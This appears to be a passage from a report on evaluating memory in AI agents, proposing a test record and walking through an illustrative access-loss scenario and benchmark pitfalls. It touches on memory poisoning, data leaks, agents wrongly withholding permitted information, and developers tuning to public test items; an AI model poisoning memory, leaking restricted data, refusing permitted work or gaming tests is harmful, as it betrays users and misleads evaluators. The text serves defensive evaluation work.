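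One way to measure this trade-off is to list where each item must be available and where it must not be. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) does this for several users who work with several agents. Each user has a preferred file name that applies with every agent, while the sign-off date they want depends on the software the agent runs on. Personal details may stay in their owner's memory, but the system must not store issued identifiers anywhere. Comparing the system's memory with this list shows both missing memories and memories in the wrong place.

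### A minimum test record

The table below lists what testers would need to report for someone else to interpret their results. It draws on the methods and weaknesses of the studies discussed so far. It is not a published standard, and no organisation has adopted it.

| Field | What the tester records |
|---|---|
| System boundary | The model, agent software, memory software, settings, tools and permissions, and every place that can keep a copy |
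| Threat model | What the attacker can reach, knows and wants, or which ordinary error the test covers |
| History | What the memory already contained, how much, and how closely it resembled the test tasks |
| Matched controls | The same tasks without the memory, the planted item or the deletion |
| Rates by phase | How often the system saved, retrieved and acted on an item, with every denominator |
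| Consequence | What happened in the affected service and how much harm it did |
| Disclosure | Who received information they should not have, and who was wrongly refused it |
| Deletion residue | What testers could recover before and after deletion, and through which channels |
| Recovery | Whether the harmful item went, the legitimate ones stayed and the problem came back |
| Usefulness | Legitimate entries saved and authorised tasks completed, compared with no memory and with plain search |
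| Uncertainty | The number of independent histories, repeated runs, scoring errors and statistical intervals |
| Retest triggers | The changes after which the result no longer applies |

A standard has to define the boundary of the tested system precisely because the same memory product can behave very differently inside different agents. For MemSecBench, Chen and colleagues define a tested configuration as the agent software, the served model and the full memory set-up, including the storage settings and the adapter that connects memory to the agent. They also give no credit for defence at later stages when an attack fails to enter memory. Such a failed attack doesn't show whether the agent would resist a poisoned entry that had been stored.

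More controls can help locate a failure. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tests whether agents disclose private facts that they could work out from several sessions. The model answers each request under four conditions: with no history, with the full text of every session, with up to five items that the memory system retrieves, and with everything in the memory store. If the model reveals the secret only when it gets the full sessions, the memory system probably lost the necessary details when it saved those sessions. If the model reveals the secret from the whole store but not from the retrieved items, the store still holds the information and another search might find it.

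Testers also need evidence that a retrieved memory influenced the agent. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) introduces MemUse, a method in which a judge model examines each memory together with the information the agent already had, what the agent did next and the result. If the user's request already contains an address, the agent's use of that address is poor evidence that the stored copy affected the agent.

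Testers can measure consequences by running the same task with a clean memory and an altered one, then comparing the losses. Lin and colleagues call the difference counterfactual memory regret. If the loss is in dollars, a wrong transfer of $10,000 counts a thousand times as much as one of $10, whereas an attack success rate counts each as one success.

Tests of recovery should also cover later sessions. In a study of agents that learned skills from their own past work, removing the harmful skills restored little of the lost performance. Removing everything derived from them restored more, but not all of it. Lin and colleagues suggest following a repaired agent through further updates to see whether the fault returns, whether normal work resumes and whether the repair uses more resources than rereading the permitted sources.

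### A collaborator who loses access and gets it back

Lin and colleagues outline a test of a project assistant that stores a restricted release configuration, the settings a team uses to publish its software. The assistant uses this configuration to write handover notes for a collaborator, called Omar here. The tester makes several copies of the same project history and changes one thing in each. Omar keeps his access in one copy, loses it in another, and loses and later regains it in a third. In a separate copy, the project owner deletes the configuration and an operator then restores an older snapshot.

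Omar's notes should leave out the configuration while he has no access to it and include it again once he regains access. After the restoration, the assistant should have its old memories back, except for the configuration the owner deleted, and should follow the current access rules.

The table shows how a tester might fill in the record. **All the numbers are illustrative.**

| Field | Illustrative entry |
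|---|---|
| System boundary | One version of the model and assistant, with its notes, summaries, search index, unfinished plans and nightly snapshots |
| Threat model | No attacker; Omar asks ordinary questions from his own account and cannot open the files |
| History | 50 invented projects, each with about 300 entries and one restricted configuration |
| Matched controls | Omar never loses access; nobody deletes the configuration; the memory is off |
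| Rates by phase | The system saves the configuration in 50 of 50 projects. After Omar loses access, a search still returns it to him in 6 of 50 |
| Consequence | The mail log confirms that Omar receives it in 2 of those 6; each time, the team spends four hours replacing server keys |
| Disclosure | Wrongly included in 2 of 50 notes. Correctly included in 47 of 50 when Omar keeps his access and 38 of 50 after he regains it |
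| Deletion residue | At least one of 20 questions from the project owner recovers it in 50 of 50 projects before deletion and 3 of 50 afterwards |
| Recovery | After the restoration, at least one question recovers it in 11 of 50. All permitted entries return in 49 of 50 |
| Usefulness | The assistant completes a release that needs a different, permitted configuration in 46 of 50 projects with memory, 40 with plain search and 4 with neither |
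| Uncertainty | The 95% interval for 2 leaks in 50 is about 0.5% to 14%; two people check every verdict |
| Retest triggers | A new model, or a change to the memory software, access rules, tools or snapshot procedure |

If the tester had checked only the notes that Omar received after losing access, the assistant would have passed in 48 of 50 projects. But the search results show that the configuration also reached the model in four of those 48 projects, and the model happened to leave it out of the notes. A different request might have led the model to include it.

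Comparing 47 with 38 shows the opposite error. Omar has the same rights in both cases, but the assistant withholds the configuration more often if he was once locked out. Suppose nine projects changed from success to failure and none changed the other way. If the earlier loss of access had no effect, a split that one-sided would occur only about 0.4% of the time. The tester could then check whether an old refusal was among the retrieved memories. Without the control, some of these refusals might have been mistaken for good security.

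The project owner asks the questions in the deletion test so that a lack of access cannot explain a refusal. Restoring the snapshot raises the number of projects with recoverable information from 3 to 11, which suggests that the operator brought back copies without applying later deletions. If only one of the 20 questions recovers information in each of those 11 projects, all 11 would still pass verified forgetting with a 5% limit. A good record would therefore include the average exposure and the number of secrets that at least one question recovered.

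The last task involves a different configuration and tests whether the assistant can still do useful work. An assistant that refused all of Omar's requests would never leak the restricted configuration to him, but it would fail this task.

### What a standards body could adopt now

Definitions, reporting rules and some test protocols are ready to be standardised. Testers already have workable terms for insertion, retrieval, later use and deletion residue, and a common definition of "attack success rate" would stop papers from using it for different things. Reporting rules are ready because testers can state the history, settings and denominators for any memory design. The protocols that are ready include testing across sessions and starting the attack and repair tests from identical copies of the agent's memory.

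There is not enough evidence to set universal pass marks. An acceptable failure rate depends on what the agent does and how often the problem arises, and small changes to a system can greatly change its score. In Mishra's tests, changing how the memory worked altered task success by up to 60 percentage points. As of late October 2026, none of the frameworks compared earlier set a maximum rate for poisoning, leaks or failed deletion, and a limit taken from a current benchmark would look better supported than it is.

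Small tests make a pass mark especially unreliable. Jiang and colleagues used 24 episodes for each risk in MemRiskBench. An 80% pass mark would separate a model that passed 20 episodes from one that passed 19, a difference that could easily be chance. Supporting a claim that the true failure rate is below 1% would take about 300 independent trials without a failure.

Shortening a test to save money can also make it miss the riskiest systems. Jiang and colleagues tried reducing their 120 episodes to 24. Random selections identified only 60% of the high-risk models on average, and selections balanced across the five risks identified 34.5%. A method designed to keep high-risk models identifiable found all of them, but it chose the episodes using results from the same models. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the selection without the smallest model, 20 of the 24 episodes concerned conflicting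 memories. The omitted model scored 81.2% on them, even though it had passed only 1 of 24 leakage episodes in the full benchmark.

A strict limit is reasonable for some requirements, such as access rules, which ordinary software can enforce without relying on a model's judgement. Lin and colleagues describe experiments in which separate stores, ownership filters and a final ownership check could each block leaks from a pooled memory. A standard could therefore fail any system that returns another customer's entry in a scripted search.

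For other risks, the company using the agent could set its own limit, based on its exposure and the damage a failure would cause. It should record that limit before anyone runs the test, as Lin and colleagues require for $\varepsilon$ and $u_{\min}$. A vendor that chose the limit afterwards could set it just above its own failure rate.

### Who should test, and with what questions

Developers can inspect files, indexes and snapshots that outside auditors usually cannot reach, but they have an incentive to choose favourable settings and histories. In an outside audit of commercial agents, *FORGETMENOT* (2026) found that the agents stored a broad range of personal and sensitive details, only some of which appeared in the visible memory or in answers to general questions. Complete deletion greatly reduced leaks, but some information could sometimes still be recovered. Such an audit can show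 that deletion failed, but if it finds nothing, copies may still remain in files the auditors could not open.

An independent laboratory with access to a test copy of the product could do both jobs. The developer would provide the logs and stored files, and the laboratory would choose the histories, attacks and questions. Running the tests can be inexpensive. Mishra scored 23,440 episodes for $42.57, although with relatively cheap models and short tasks. Building realistic histories and having people check the scoring would probably cost far more.

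Developers may also tune their products to a known test, which Spivack and Rosenberger warn about for privacy benchmarks. MemRiskBench's public release includes all its episodes, so other researchers can check the results, but developers can also train on the episodes. A certification test could instead publish its method and a few examples but keep the actual items private. The laboratory could generate new names, secrets and event orders for each round, and have people check that the new items are as difficult as the old ones.

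The agent should not be able to tell what each question is testing. *GateMem* already takes this precaution. *MemSecBench* uses the same repair request in every case, so the wording does not reveal which memory is harmful.

An agent with memory can also store the test itself. If a laboratory reuses an account, the agent may remember a question from the previous round or a tester's correction. The laboratory should therefore start each run from a fresh account or a verified copy of the memory. If the product runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may also keep every question in its logs. The safest approach is to treat those questions as public after one use, replace them for the next product and publish the old ones so that others can check the scoring.
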